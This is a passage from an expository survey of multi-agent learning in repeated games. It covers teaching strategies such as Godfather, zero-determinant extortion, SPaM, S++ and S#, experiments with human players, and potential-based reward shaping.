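| Prisoner's dilemma, no memory | 1.179 | 1.202 | 1.383 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, remembers | 1.204 | 1.198 | 2.947 |
| Chicken, no memory | 2.452 | 3.375 | 2.849 |
| Chicken, remembers | 2.868 | 3.374 | 2.948 |

A learner that has settled on cooperation still defects in 5 percent of rounds, because half of its random moves are defections. This explains why Godfather always earned slightly less than 3 with the remembering learner. If Godfather answers each random defection with one of its own, its expected payoff is 2.805 in assurance and 2.9475 in the other two games, almost exactly what Littman and Stone measured. The remembering learner must therefore have cooperated in nearly every round when it was not exploring.

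In the assurance game, a player gets 2 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Bully always cooperates, and both learners learned to cooperate with it. Godfather did no better with the memoryless learner than a second memoryless learner did. Like tit-for-tat earlier, Godfather cooperates only as often as a memoryless learner does. With these payoffs, cooperating is better only if the learner already cooperates more than half the time, so a learner that mostly defects early on tends to keep defecting. The average payoff suggests that only about one run in five ended in cooperation. Godfather's threat, which this learner can't recognise, therefore works less well here than Bully's steady cooperation.

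In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully defects and the learner does too. Only Godfather and the learner with memory reached mutual cooperation, and that learner needed to remember only its own last action. With the memoryless learner, Godfather's payoff varied a lot between runs (mean 1.383, standard deviation 0.324). Stone and Littman report that Godfather got this learner to cooperate for short periods. Those periods made up about 13 percent of rounds, assuming the learner played like the one with memory during them and defected otherwise.

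*Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024) reports a similar effect in a population where each Q-learner had up to four tit-for-tat neighbours. Learners with no tit-for-tat neighbours came to prefer defection in every state. Those with one began to cooperate, and those with two or more preferred cooperation in every state.

In Littman and Stone's version of chicken, a player earns 3.5 for defecting against a cooperator and 1.5 for cooperating with a defector. Bully always defects, and the learner cooperates except when it moves at random, so Bully earns 3.375 and the learner about 1.475. When Godfather plays the learner with memory, both earn about 2.95. Bully therefore earns 0.43 more per round than Godfather, while the learner earns nearly 1.5 less against Bully than against Godfather.

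In chicken, two remembering learners consistently came close to mutual cooperation, as did Godfather and the memoryless learner. This was surprising because a learner that remembers only its own moves can't carry out a threat, and a learner with no memory can't connect a threat with its cause. Littman and Stone's preliminary explanation is that the players cooperate for a while, and then a learner tries defecting, which earns a high payoff at first. Once the partner adapts or punishes, defecting stops earning that payoff, and the learner goes back to cooperating. The cycle takes a few dozen rounds and resembles those of memoryless learners in the prisoner's dilemma. Because of such cycles, a high average payoff does not prove that the learner has understood a threat.

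### Fixing the relation between the payoffs

Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player who commits to a suitable memory-one strategy can force the two players' long-run average payoffs to satisfy a linear equation, whatever the other player does. This is much more control than one would expect from tit-for-tat.

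Hao, Li and Zhou (2018), in *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give a short route to the result. Write the outcome of a round with the teacher's move first, so that CD means the teacher cooperated and the learner defected. Let v be the long-run share of rounds with each outcome, and p the probability that the teacher cooperates after it. The teacher cooperates in a share v(CC) + v(CD) of rounds. Its share of cooperation one round later is the sum of p times v over all four outcomes. In a long game these two shares are equal, so

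[p(CC) − 1] · v(CC) + [p(CD) − 1] · v(CD) + p(DC) · v(DC) + p(DD) · v(DD) = 0

The learner can change the shares v, but only the teacher sets the four coefficients. Suppose the teacher sets each coefficient to a times its own payoff in that outcome, plus b times the learner's payoff, plus a constant c. The left side then equals a·s(T) + b·s(L) + c, where s(T) and s(L) are the average payoffs of the teacher and the learner. This total must be zero against every opponent. Press and Dyson reached the same conclusion by making a determinant equal zero, and they called these *zero-determinant strategies*.

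The teacher can't enforce every equation, because its four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, write the most useful family as

s(T) − O = χ · [s(L) − O]

The baseline O lies between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, which are 1 and 3 in the standard game. When χ = 1, both players get the same payoff and the strategy is *fair*, as tit-for-tat is. When χ is above 1 and O is 1, the strategy is *extortionate*, meaning the teacher's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is χ times the learner's. When χ is above 1 and O is 3, it is *generous*, meaning the teacher's shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff is χ times the learner's.

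The table gives one strategy of each kind, as probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD. The last two columns show the teacher's and the learner's average payoffs, calculated directly from the strategies.

| Kind | Teacher's strategy | Learner always defects | Learner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Extortionate, χ = 3 | 11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0 | 1, 1 | 3.73, 1.91 |
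| Generous, χ = 3 | 1, 2/11, 1, 4/11 | 0.69, 2.23 | 3, 3 |

The extortionate strategy is Press and Dyson's example. Readers can check it by comparing each coefficient with (teacher's payoff − 1) − 3 × (learner's payoff − 1).

| Last round | Chance that the teacher cooperates | Coefficient | Teacher's gain − 3 × learner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| CD | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
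| DC | 7/26 | 7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every coefficient is 1/26 of the number in the last column, so the average of that column must be zero. The teacher therefore always gains three times as much as the learner.

Suppose the learner cooperates in every round, and let c be the share of rounds in which the teacher also cooperates. The teacher cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation and with probability 7/26 after it has defected. So c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), which gives c = 7/11. The learner gets 3 when the teacher cooperates and 0 when it defects, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The teacher averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73.

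This is extortion in the exact sense. The learner does best by cooperating in every round, yet it receives only a quarter of the joint gain over mutual defection. A higher χ raises the teacher's best payoff, (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ), towards 13/3. But it also lowers the learner's, (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ), towards 1, which weakens the learner's incentive to cooperate.

A teacher can also use an *equalizer*, a strategy that fixes the learner's average payoff at a chosen value between 1 and 3. A learner facing an equalizer has nothing to learn, since all its strategies yield the same payoff. Press and Dyson pointed out that the teacher could slowly vary the value, raising it whenever the learner's last 1,000 moves have some desired property. In principle, this would let a teacher reward almost any target behaviour. The changes would have to be slow because both players need time to see how each other's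 play affects their average payoffs.

These equations hold exactly only over an infinite game. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, worked out which relations a player can still enforce in a game with discounting and how patient the players must be. They proved that a teacher who remembers only the previous round can enforce any relation that a teacher with a longer memory can. They also proved that tit-for-tat guarantees equal payoffs only when the game never ends. The error is small in a long game, because the learner can finish at most 5 points ahead of tit-for-tat in total, or 0.05 a round over 100 rounds.

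### Learners and people facing extortion

Press and Dyson tested extortion with χ = 5 on simulated learners that repeatedly made small changes to their strategies to raise their payoffs. In every run, including many beyond the ten they plotted, the extortioner ended up with its maximum payoff of 3.94 and the learner with 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens. Their calculation also shows that a learner that starts by always defecting has no incentive to start cooperating unless the payoffs for defecting on a cooperator and cooperating with a defector add up to more than twice the payoff for mutual defection. Chen and Fu found that when the sum is smaller, an extortioner can even earn less than its opponent.

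Hao and colleagues tried four committed teachers against a Q-learner that maximised its average payoff, in a game paying 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They loosened Press and Dyson's equation to inequalities, so a teacher could confine the payoffs to a region instead of a line. One teacher used the probabilities 1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0. It stayed ahead of the learner for a long time before play settled on mutual cooperation, so a teacher can protect itself during learning without taking a larger share at the end. Another used 5/7, 0, 1 and 0, and each improvement by the learner raised the teacher's payoff by more than the learner's. Hao and colleagues plotted only one game for each teacher, so it is unclear how often these outcomes occur. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that teachers trained against naive learners also learn extortion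 without being programmed to use it.

People proved harder to extort. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. The students did not know they were playing a program. Both extortionate programs earned more on average than their partners, but they earned only €0.192 to €0.208 a round, while the generous programs earned €0.235 to €0.237. The students cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds against the extortionate programs and in 67.7 percent against the generous ones.

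Against generous programs, students' cooperation rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. Against extortionate ones it rose only from 30 to 40 percent, a change that was not statistically significant, and a third of the students never cooperated in the last ten rounds. The incentives to cooperate were similar in both conditions, so money alone doesn't explain the difference. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percent less lost about €0.011 a round, while the program lost €0.029. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

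Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students in the earlier experiment had too little time to learn and would have treated a machine differently. They matched 256 students against the stronger programs from that experiment, both with χ = 3, for either 60 or 500 rounds. Only some of the students knew that they faced a computer. The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when the game was long and the students knew about the computer, averaging 2.943 a round against 2.263. The students cooperated at similar rates in that condition, 68 and 65 percent. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.127, more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

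That result makes people look more like the learners in Press and Dyson's simulations, though only when fairness towards another person is not at stake. Even then, some students had not increased their cooperation after 500 rounds. Generosity taught cooperation about as well as extortion did, since students cooperated about equally often with each program. The equations that the programs enforced imply that students earned about 2.75 a round with the generous program and 1.65 with the extortionate one. The generous program took most of the loss from students' mistakes and refusals to cooperate.

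### Finding a payoff-fixing strategy from experience

Press and Dyson's formulas require a known game with two actions. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for a teacher to discover such a strategy while playing. The method also covers *stochastic games*, in which payoffs depend on a changing state, such as who has access to a resource.

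The teacher starts with the relation it wants. Let Φ(s, x, y) be the chosen combination of the two players' payoffs, plus a constant, when the teacher plays x and the learner plays y in state s. The aim is for Φ to average zero over the game. McAvoy and colleagues proved that a strategy achieves this if the teacher can find a function ψ such that, for every state and pair of actions,

Φ(s, x, y) = ψ(s, x) − δ · E[ψ(s′, x′)] − (1 − δ) · E[ψ(s₀, x₀)]

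Here E is the expected value, s′ and x′ are the next state and the teacher's next action, and s₀ and x₀ are the initial state and action. In the discounted sum of Φ, each δ · ψ(s′, x′) cancels the ψ term of the following round, leaving only the opening ψ, which the last term removes. In a simple repeated game, the teacher's next move therefore offsets, on average, the effect of the learner's last move on the balance of payoffs.

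The teacher, called an *enforcer*, uses one neural network for its strategy and another for ψ. After each round, it measures the difference between the two sides of the equation and adjusts both networks to reduce it. It observes both players' payoffs but never tries to raise its own. It can train against opponents that play at random, because the equation must hold against every opponent.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, with games lasting 100 rounds on average, an enforcer aiming for equal payoffs trained against 100 random opponents in turn. By the end, every opponent's payoff was nearly equal to the enforcer's, and the enforcer had in effect learned tit-for-tat. The method worked similarly in a game with two alternating states. In another game, players could cooperate mildly or fully, and the joint result was best when both cooperated mildly. A self-interested opponent would have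 earned most against the enforcer by cooperating mildly. When McAvoy and colleagues set a generous payoff relation that no strategy can enforce in that game as the target, the enforcer missed it but still made mild cooperation the opponent's best choice.

Another advantage of equal payoffs for a teacher is that any change that raises the learner's payoff also raises the teacher's. McAvoy and colleagues contrast this with a teacher that plays win-stay, lose-shift. A learner also comes to cooperate with this teacher, but more slowly, and the teacher's payoff can fall along the way.

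The hardest test pitted the enforcer against a policy-gradient learner and put several rounds without payoffs between successive rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Over 100 runs, both players' payoffs rose on average. Some learners quickly reached mutual cooperation, while others had made little progress after 100 games. In one of the slow runs, the enforcer's strategy already made cooperation the most profitable choice, but the learner had not learned to cooperate. McAvoy and colleagues count this run as a success because their goal was to align incentives, though it was a failure by the learner's cooperation rate. Most of their other examples report the incentives facing all possible opponents rather than the behaviour of an actual learner.

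The teacher can instead have a social goal and keep adapting. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) simulates a game in which a player can give up 1 point to give the other 2. Two self-interested learners ended in mutual cooperation in only about 6 percent of 100,000 runs. The researchers then replaced one with a learner that tries to shrink the payoff gap when the gap is large and to raise the total payoff when the gap is small. Most runs then ended in cooperation. Starting from mutual defection, this learner cooperates at a loss until it finds a conditional strategy that makes cooperating worthwhile for the other player.

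### Opponents that don't adapt

All of these teachers depend on the other player changing, which is a serious weakness when it doesn't. Against a player that always defects, tit-for-tat loses 1 point in the first round and nothing afterwards, and an extortioner loses little or nothing. But the generous strategy in the earlier table earns 0.69 a round, below its security level of 1, for as long as the game lasts. A generous teacher therefore needs evidence that its opponent is learning, or a limit on how long it will try to teach.

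Extortion has a different problem with fixed opponents. Hao and colleagues ran a tournament of 23 programs, each playing 200-round matches against all the others. An extortioner with χ = 2 beat 19 of them in individual matches but tied for last place on total score, with 0.45 a round. A generous strategy came first with 1.66, and tit-for-tat earned 1.44. Most of the extortioner's opponents would never learn to cooperate with it, so it usually outscored them but still earned little. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also found that extortioners do poorly in large evolving populations and that generous strategies replace them.

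Two committed teachers can do even worse against each other. Two Bullies playing chicken both defect forever. Once two extortioners both defect in the same round, they defect forever. Two Godfathers can sustain cooperation if they aim for the same targetable pair, but if their targets differ, they may keep punishing each other.

When only one of two players has a fixed strategy, the other has to adapt, even if it set out to teach. Chen and Fu identified strategies they call *unbending*, against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. For example, when the generous strategy in the table meets an extortioner with factor χ, both players' equations must hold, so the extortioner earns (7χ − 1)/(3χ − 1). That is 3 when χ = 1 but only 2.5 when χ = 3. An extortioner that adjusts χ to raise its own payoff will therefore become fair. Extortion works best for a player that adapts more slowly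 than its opponent, or not at all. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes two extortioners that kept learning and pushed each other into cooperation.

A learner that understands this has a reason to resist. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Refusing to cooperate makes sense only if the teacher might lower its demands. Littman and Stone noted that a player may gain by appearing too simple to understand threats, since nobody then has a reason to threaten it. In experiments between people, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021, *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*) found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion made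 cooperation collapse.

A player facing an unknown opponent doesn't know whether to commit or adapt. Littman and Stone suggested mixing the two according to how the opponent behaves, as human bidders do when they make threats in some auctions and give in to threats in others.

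## Agents that teach and follow at the same time: from SPaM to S#

A committed teacher wastes effort on opponents that can't learn and turns down good offers from other teachers. A follower, such as an ordinary Q-learner, can accept a good offer but never makes one. *Learning to Teach and Follow in Repeated Games* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2005) presented an agent that tries to teach and follow in the same round. Crandall and Goodrich designed the agent, SPaM (Social and Payoff Maximizing), to fix faults in an extended version of Godfather.

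### Godfather++ and its faults

*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) presents the extended version, which Crandall and Goodrich call Godfather++. It first computes a *target solution*, either one pair of actions or a repeating sequence of pairs. A player's advantage is its average payoff minus its security level, and the target is the solution with the largest product of the two players' advantages. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the target is mutual cooperation, which scores 2 × 2 = 4, while taking turns exploiting each other scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

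Godfather++ plays its part of the target as long as the learner does. After a deviation, it holds the learner to its security level for n rounds. It calculates n from the payoffs so that the learner never gains by deviating, which Godfather's single round of punishment could not ensure.

Crandall and Goodrich mainly objected that n may be larger than necessary. During a long punishment, everything the learner tries earns little, including cooperation, so it struggles to tell which action is being punished. Many learners also remember only the last round or two and cannot connect a late punishment with its cause. Godfather++ also ignores the payoff the teacher loses by punishing, and it gives the players no way to resynchronize when the target is a sequence. It can't accept a slightly different deal that the other player proposes, and it has to know both players' payoffs and see all their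 moves. SPaM addresses the length of punishment, the teacher's losses and the problem with sequences, but keeps the other limitations.

### The guilt account

SPaM aims for the same target solution as Godfather++. If the target is a sequence, SPaM stays at the current step until both players have played it. It also keeps a running total of what each player has gained by deviating, called that player's *guilt*, and stops punishing once the gain is gone.

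Both accounts start at zero. In the table, G is a player's guilt before the round, r is its payoff in the round, and r* is its average payoff under the target solution. The small positive number ε makes the punishment slightly larger than the gain.

| Player's guilt | Player's move | Other player | Player's guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Target action | Anything | None |
| None | Deviates | Is guilty | None, because the deviation is a justified punishment |
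| None | Deviates | Is not guilty | r − r* + ε, or none if this is not positive |
| Guilty | Target action | Plays target action | None |
| Guilty | Target action | Deviates | G + r − r*, or none if this is not positive |
| Guilty | Deviates | Anything | G + r − r*, but at least ε |

The fourth row clears a player's guilt whenever both players play the target. Otherwise the player might later be punished just after cooperating and attribute the punishment to cooperating. Under the last row, a guilty player stays guilty as long as it keeps deviating.

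Here is how the account works in the standard prisoner's dilemma, with ε set to 0.1.

| Round | SPaM | Learner | Learner's payoff | Learner's guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 5 | 5 − 3 + 0.1 = 2.1 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 1 | 2.1 + 1 − 3 = 0.1 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 0.1 + 0 − 3 = −2.9, so none |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 0 |

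The learner earns 6 over rounds 2 to 4, whereas steady cooperation would have earned it 9. If it had cooperated in round 3, its guilt would have dropped to −0.9 and the punishment would have ended there. If it never stops defecting, its guilt stays at 0.1 and SPaM never stops punishing it.

SPaM applies the same rules to itself, which helps it recover from mistakes. Suppose two SPaM agents are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The other defects in the next round without incurring guilt, while the first accepts the punishment and cooperates. Both then go back to cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players would keep retaliating in turn until another mistake interrupted them.

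### Choosing an action

SPaM gives every action two scores. The *teacher utility* T measures how well the action encourages the other player to play its part of the target. If the other player has no guilt, T is 1 for SPaM's target action and −1 for everything else. If the other player is guilty, the score for action a is

T(a) = other player's target payoff − its expected payoff if SPaM plays a − E

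where E is the punishment required in this round. E equals the other player's guilt, but never more than the gap between its target payoff and its security level, since no teacher can count on taking away more than that. SPaM estimates the expected payoff from what the other player did in earlier rounds when it was guilty.

After round 2 in the example, the learner's guilt is 2.1 and the gap is 3 − 1 = 2, so E is 2. Suppose the learner has cooperated in half of the rounds in which it was guilty. Its expected payoff is then 0.5 if SPaM defects and 4 if SPaM cooperates, so T is 3 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.5 for defecting and 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 for cooperating.

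The *follower utility* F estimates SPaM's own payoff from an action. Any learning algorithm can supply it. Crandall and Goodrich used a form of *fictitious play*, which looks for the best response on the assumption that the other player will keep choosing each action as often as it has so far.

In 90 percent of rounds, SPaM picks the action with the highest F among those whose T is at least zero. If no action qualifies, it plays the one with the highest T. When several actions would punish the other player enough, this rule selects the one that reduces SPaM's own payoff least. In another 8 percent of rounds SPaM ignores T and maximises F, and in the last 2 percent it acts at random. In battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, Godfather++ has to punish for three rounds, while SPaM usually doesn't need to punish.

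Knobbout and Vreeswijk (2011), in *Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following*, object that guilt has little scientific basis and that an opponent will find SPaM's behaviour hard to predict. Unpredictability is a serious flaw in a teacher, because the learner has to work out what it is being punished for. Knobbout and Vreeswijk prefer an agent that teaches first and follows only if teaching fails. SPaM also follows in a rather narrow sense, since it submits to punishment for breaking its own target solution but never adopts a target proposed by another player.

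### SPaM against learners

Crandall and Goodrich paired SPaM with itself, with fictitious play and with WoLF-PHC, a learner that changes its strategy slowly when it is doing well and quickly when it is doing badly. They ran 50 trials of each pairing, and 5 percent of all moves were switched to the opposite of the player's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, SPaM scored nearly 3 a round with each partner. In a version of chicken where mutual cooperation gives each player 4, it scored nearly 4. It outperformed both other algorithms in both games.

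SPaM was less successful in the "tricky game", in which the row player's payoff comes first.

| Tricky game | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |
| b | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

The target is for the row player to play a and the column player to play b. Suppose SPaM is the row player and the column player switches to a. The column player earns 3 instead of 2, so its guilt is 1.1. SPaM punishes it by playing b, but the column player can still get 1 by going back to b. Its guilt is then 1.1 + 1 − 2 = 0.1, so SPaM has to punish it again. With only one round of punishment, the column player would have earned 3 + 1 over the two rounds, the same as by complying in both.

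Both punishments end with the two players choosing b. SPaM punishes again after the first and goes back to the target after the second. All the learners in the experiment remembered only the last round, so they couldn't tell these two situations apart. SPaM still earned more than fictitious play and WoLF-PHC in both roles, but less than it could have with partners that remembered more.

In *Introducing decision entrustment mechanism into repeated bilateral agent interactions*, Hao and Leung (2014) later measured the joint payoff of SPaM and its partner. They averaged it over 50 runs and left out the first 500 rounds.

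| SPaM's partner | Prisoner's dilemma (target 6) | Chicken (target 8) | Tricky game (target 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 5.23 | 7.34 | 4.56 |
| WoLF-PHC | 5.20 | 7.40 | 4.50 |
| Fictitious play | 5.40 | 7.82 | 4.68 |

Two defectors would earn a total of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, so SPaM achieved 80 to 85 percent of the possible gain. Hao and Leung attribute the shortfall to learners that misread punishments. In round 4 of the earlier example, for instance, the learner plays the action SPaM is meant to teach and gets the worst payoff in the game.

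Their own agent, TaFSO, avoids this problem by giving both players an extra action that lets the other player choose both moves. When a learner picks this action, TaFSO chooses the outcome with the highest total payoff, provided that it gives each player more than its security level. When the learner chooses for itself, TaFSO punishes any gain. With all three learners, TaFSO reached the full target payoff in all three games. In a wider test of 57 two-by-two games in which the players want different outcomes, it again did better than SPaM. In some of those games, SPaM's punishment made deviating the learner's best response, so the learner kept doing it.

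The extra action makes learning much easier, because in the prisoner's dilemma it yields a payoff of 3 in the same round the learner chooses it. But Hao and Leung assume that both players carry out their assigned moves. This removes the chance to defect on a trusting partner, which is most of what makes the prisoner's dilemma difficult.

### Criteria for judging such agents

SPaM does worse with partners that never change. Against a player that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the best response earns 5 a round, but SPaM keeps cooperating because its partner has no guilt, and it earns little more than 3. Crandall and Goodrich considered having SPaM follow more often when teaching seemed to fail. They found no way to do this without harming its results with slow learners, which at first look the same as partners that can't learn.

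Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), had already proposed three requirements for an agent facing an unknown opponent:

- *Targeted optimality*: against any opponent in a chosen class, the agent's average payoff comes close to that of the best response.
- *Compatibility*: when two copies of the agent play each other, each gets close to the payoff of some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
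- *Safety*: against any opponent at all, the agent gets close to its security level or more.

The agent must meet these requirements with high probability and within a reasonable number of rounds. They apply only to a chosen class of opponents because no agent can do well against every opponent. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) gives the example of an opponent that cooperates for 100 rounds and then checks whether the agent has played one particular string of 100 moves. It cooperates forever if the agent has, and defects forever if not. An agent that knew the string could earn almost 5 a round, but no agent could find it by learning.

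Powers and Shoham's own algorithm starts by playing a version of Bully. If the opponent's behaviour then looks fixed, the algorithm plays a best response to it. If bullying yields a good payoff, the algorithm keeps bullying. If neither is true, it responds to the opponent's recent play. Whenever its average payoff falls too low, it switches to a strategy that guarantees its security level. In tests on a large collection of games, it earned more than its rivals against every type of opponent except itself. But it always gives way to another Bully, so a stubborn opponent can take the better outcome in chicken.

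The 2004 guarantee covers only opponents that choose their actions with fixed probabilities, which leaves out tit-for-tat. In 2005 Powers and Shoham extended their work to opponents with limited memory. Their algorithm, Manipulator, first tries to enforce a deal as Godfather does. If that fails, it switches to best responses, and if those fail too, it falls back on its security level.

These methods all require knowledge of the other player's payoffs. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) describes in detail an algorithm that does not, called M-Qubed. It is a form of Q-learning that bases its choices on recent rounds and initially estimates that every action will bring the highest possible payoff. It lowers these estimates only with experience, so it tries risky actions such as cooperation many times before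 abandoning them. If its total losses relative to its security level reach a set limit, it plays safe for the rest of the game. This rule makes it provably safe.

M-Qubed had the highest average payoff of 17 learning algorithms over twelve games, with 300,000 rounds per match. It also came first in the prisoner's dilemma, but it averaged the equivalent of only about 1.5 per round under the standard payoffs, so most of its partners had not learned to cooperate. It did poorly in games that reward bullying, finishing tenth in battle of the sexes.

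### Choosing among many teachers and followers

A few hundred thousand rounds is far too many for a game with a person. Crandall's 2014 paper introduced a faster agent, S++, which chooses among ready-made strategies called *experts*. Earlier expert algorithms tried each strategy in turn, and Crandall argued that this makes an agent's behaviour incoherent to its partner, who can't adapt to it. S++ rules out most of its experts at the start.

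It does so with an *aspiration level* α, the average payoff it believes it can achieve. Each expert has a potential, the highest payoff it could be expected to bring. S++ considers only experts whose potential is at least α, follows one of them for m rounds, and then updates α:

α ← λᵐ · α + (1 − λᵐ) · R

Here R is its average payoff over those m rounds, and λ is a number just below 1. Crandall sets λ to 0.99, so α moves about one percent of the way towards R for each round played. S++ therefore makes ambitious demands first and considers more modest deals only when those demands fail.

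*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes the version of S++ that played against people. It computes five deals, ranging from fair ones to ones that favour either player, and has two experts for each. One plays its part of the deal. The other does the same but also punishes a partner who deviates, until deviating has left the partner worse off, much like SPaM's guilt account. S++ has three other experts, including an ordinary learner and a strategy that guarantees the security level. Because it has experts for several deals, S++ can accept one that it would not have proposed, which neither Godfather++ nor SPaM can do.

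In simulated games of chicken, S++ first tried to bully a copy of itself, then moved to fair cooperation when that failed. It learned to give way to Bully, and it successfully bullied a learner that adapted.

Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms on all 144 types of two-by-two game in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. They used six measures of success and matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. S++ came first or second on every measure at every length. M-Qubed ranked third to fifth in the longest matches but between 14th and 21st in the shorter ones. Godfather did well in prisoner's dilemmas, but across all games it ranked 20th or lower in the longest matches. Algorithms that minimise regret also did badly. Powers and Shoham had already explained why this is likely. A no-regret learner defects even against tit-for-tat because it ignores how its moves affect its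 opponent's later ones.

### Playing with people

S++ was much less successful with human partners. In four games of at least 50 rounds, S++ and a person both cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. In games without an obvious cooperative action, Crandall and colleagues counted the outcome with the largest product of advantages as cooperation.

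The researchers then added *cheap talk*, non-binding messages that do not directly affect payoffs, and called the resulting agent S# (pronounced "S sharp"). Before each round, both players could send messages from a fixed list. S# generates its messages from the expert it is currently following. When following an expert that punishes, S# proposes a deal, threatens to punish deviations, and praises the partner for complying. If the partner gains by deviating, S# announces the punishment and later says that it forgives the partner. When the partner proposes a deal that meets S#'s aspiration level, S# chooses only among experts consistent with that deal. It gives less weight to messages from partners that break their own proposals, and stops sending messages to partners that repeatedly ignore its proposals.

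Three studies involved 220 people and 472 games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a turn-taking game without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Without messages, people did not often cooperate with each other or with S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair. Two copies of S# cooperated as often without messages as the pairs involving people did with messages. When the two copies could also exchange messages, they cooperated far more consistently.

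Messages may help by solving the problem that Crandall and Goodrich had found with long punishments. A person who is told "I will punish you" and why doesn't have to work out the cause from a series of low payoffs. The study did not test this explanation separately from the other things messages do, such as helping players agree on a deal, but it did find that pairs established cooperation in fewer rounds when they could talk.

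People were also less reliable than S#. They often abandoned cooperation after it had been established, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and many broke promises. S# usually did what it said it would, because its messages came from its actual plan. Crandall and colleagues estimated that if people had kept their promises and stuck to cooperation, pairs of them would have cooperated nearly as often as two copies of S#. This estimate assumes that the rest of their behaviour would have stayed the same.

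Participants could not reliably tell S# from a person, and rated the two about equally for intelligence and clarity of intention, although S# sent more threats and hostile messages and less praise. Its success may depend partly on people not knowing that it is a machine. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) found that, in two classic economic games, participants in the United States cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both.

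## Reward shaping inside the teacher's own learning

SPaM and S# teach by following rules their designers wrote by hand. A designer can instead start with an ordinary learning algorithm and add a *shaping reward*, an artificial reward that exists only in the teacher's calculations. The learner's payoffs stay the same, unlike when an outsider pays or fines the learner.

A poorly chosen shaping reward can make the teacher exploitable. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are 4 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If the teacher gives itself a bonus of 2 whenever it cooperates, it gets 5 for cooperating with a cooperator and 2 for cooperating with a defector, compared with 4 and 1 for defecting. The teacher will then cooperate whatever the learner does, and the learner will learn to exploit it by defecting.

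### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that leaves the best strategy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = δ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where δ is the discount factor. Over a whole game, these rewards add up to

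[δΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + δ[δΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potential of the starting state remains. The agent can't choose where it starts, so every strategy's total changes by the same amount and the best strategy is still the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other added reward may lead an agent to a worse strategy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, a robot that gets a bonus for approaching its goal but no penalty for moving away can collect the bonus repeatedly by going in circles.

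Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner doesn't need the extra rewards at all. It can add Φ(s) to its starting values for every action in state s. After a round, a shaped learner corrects its estimate by α times

r + δΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + δ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

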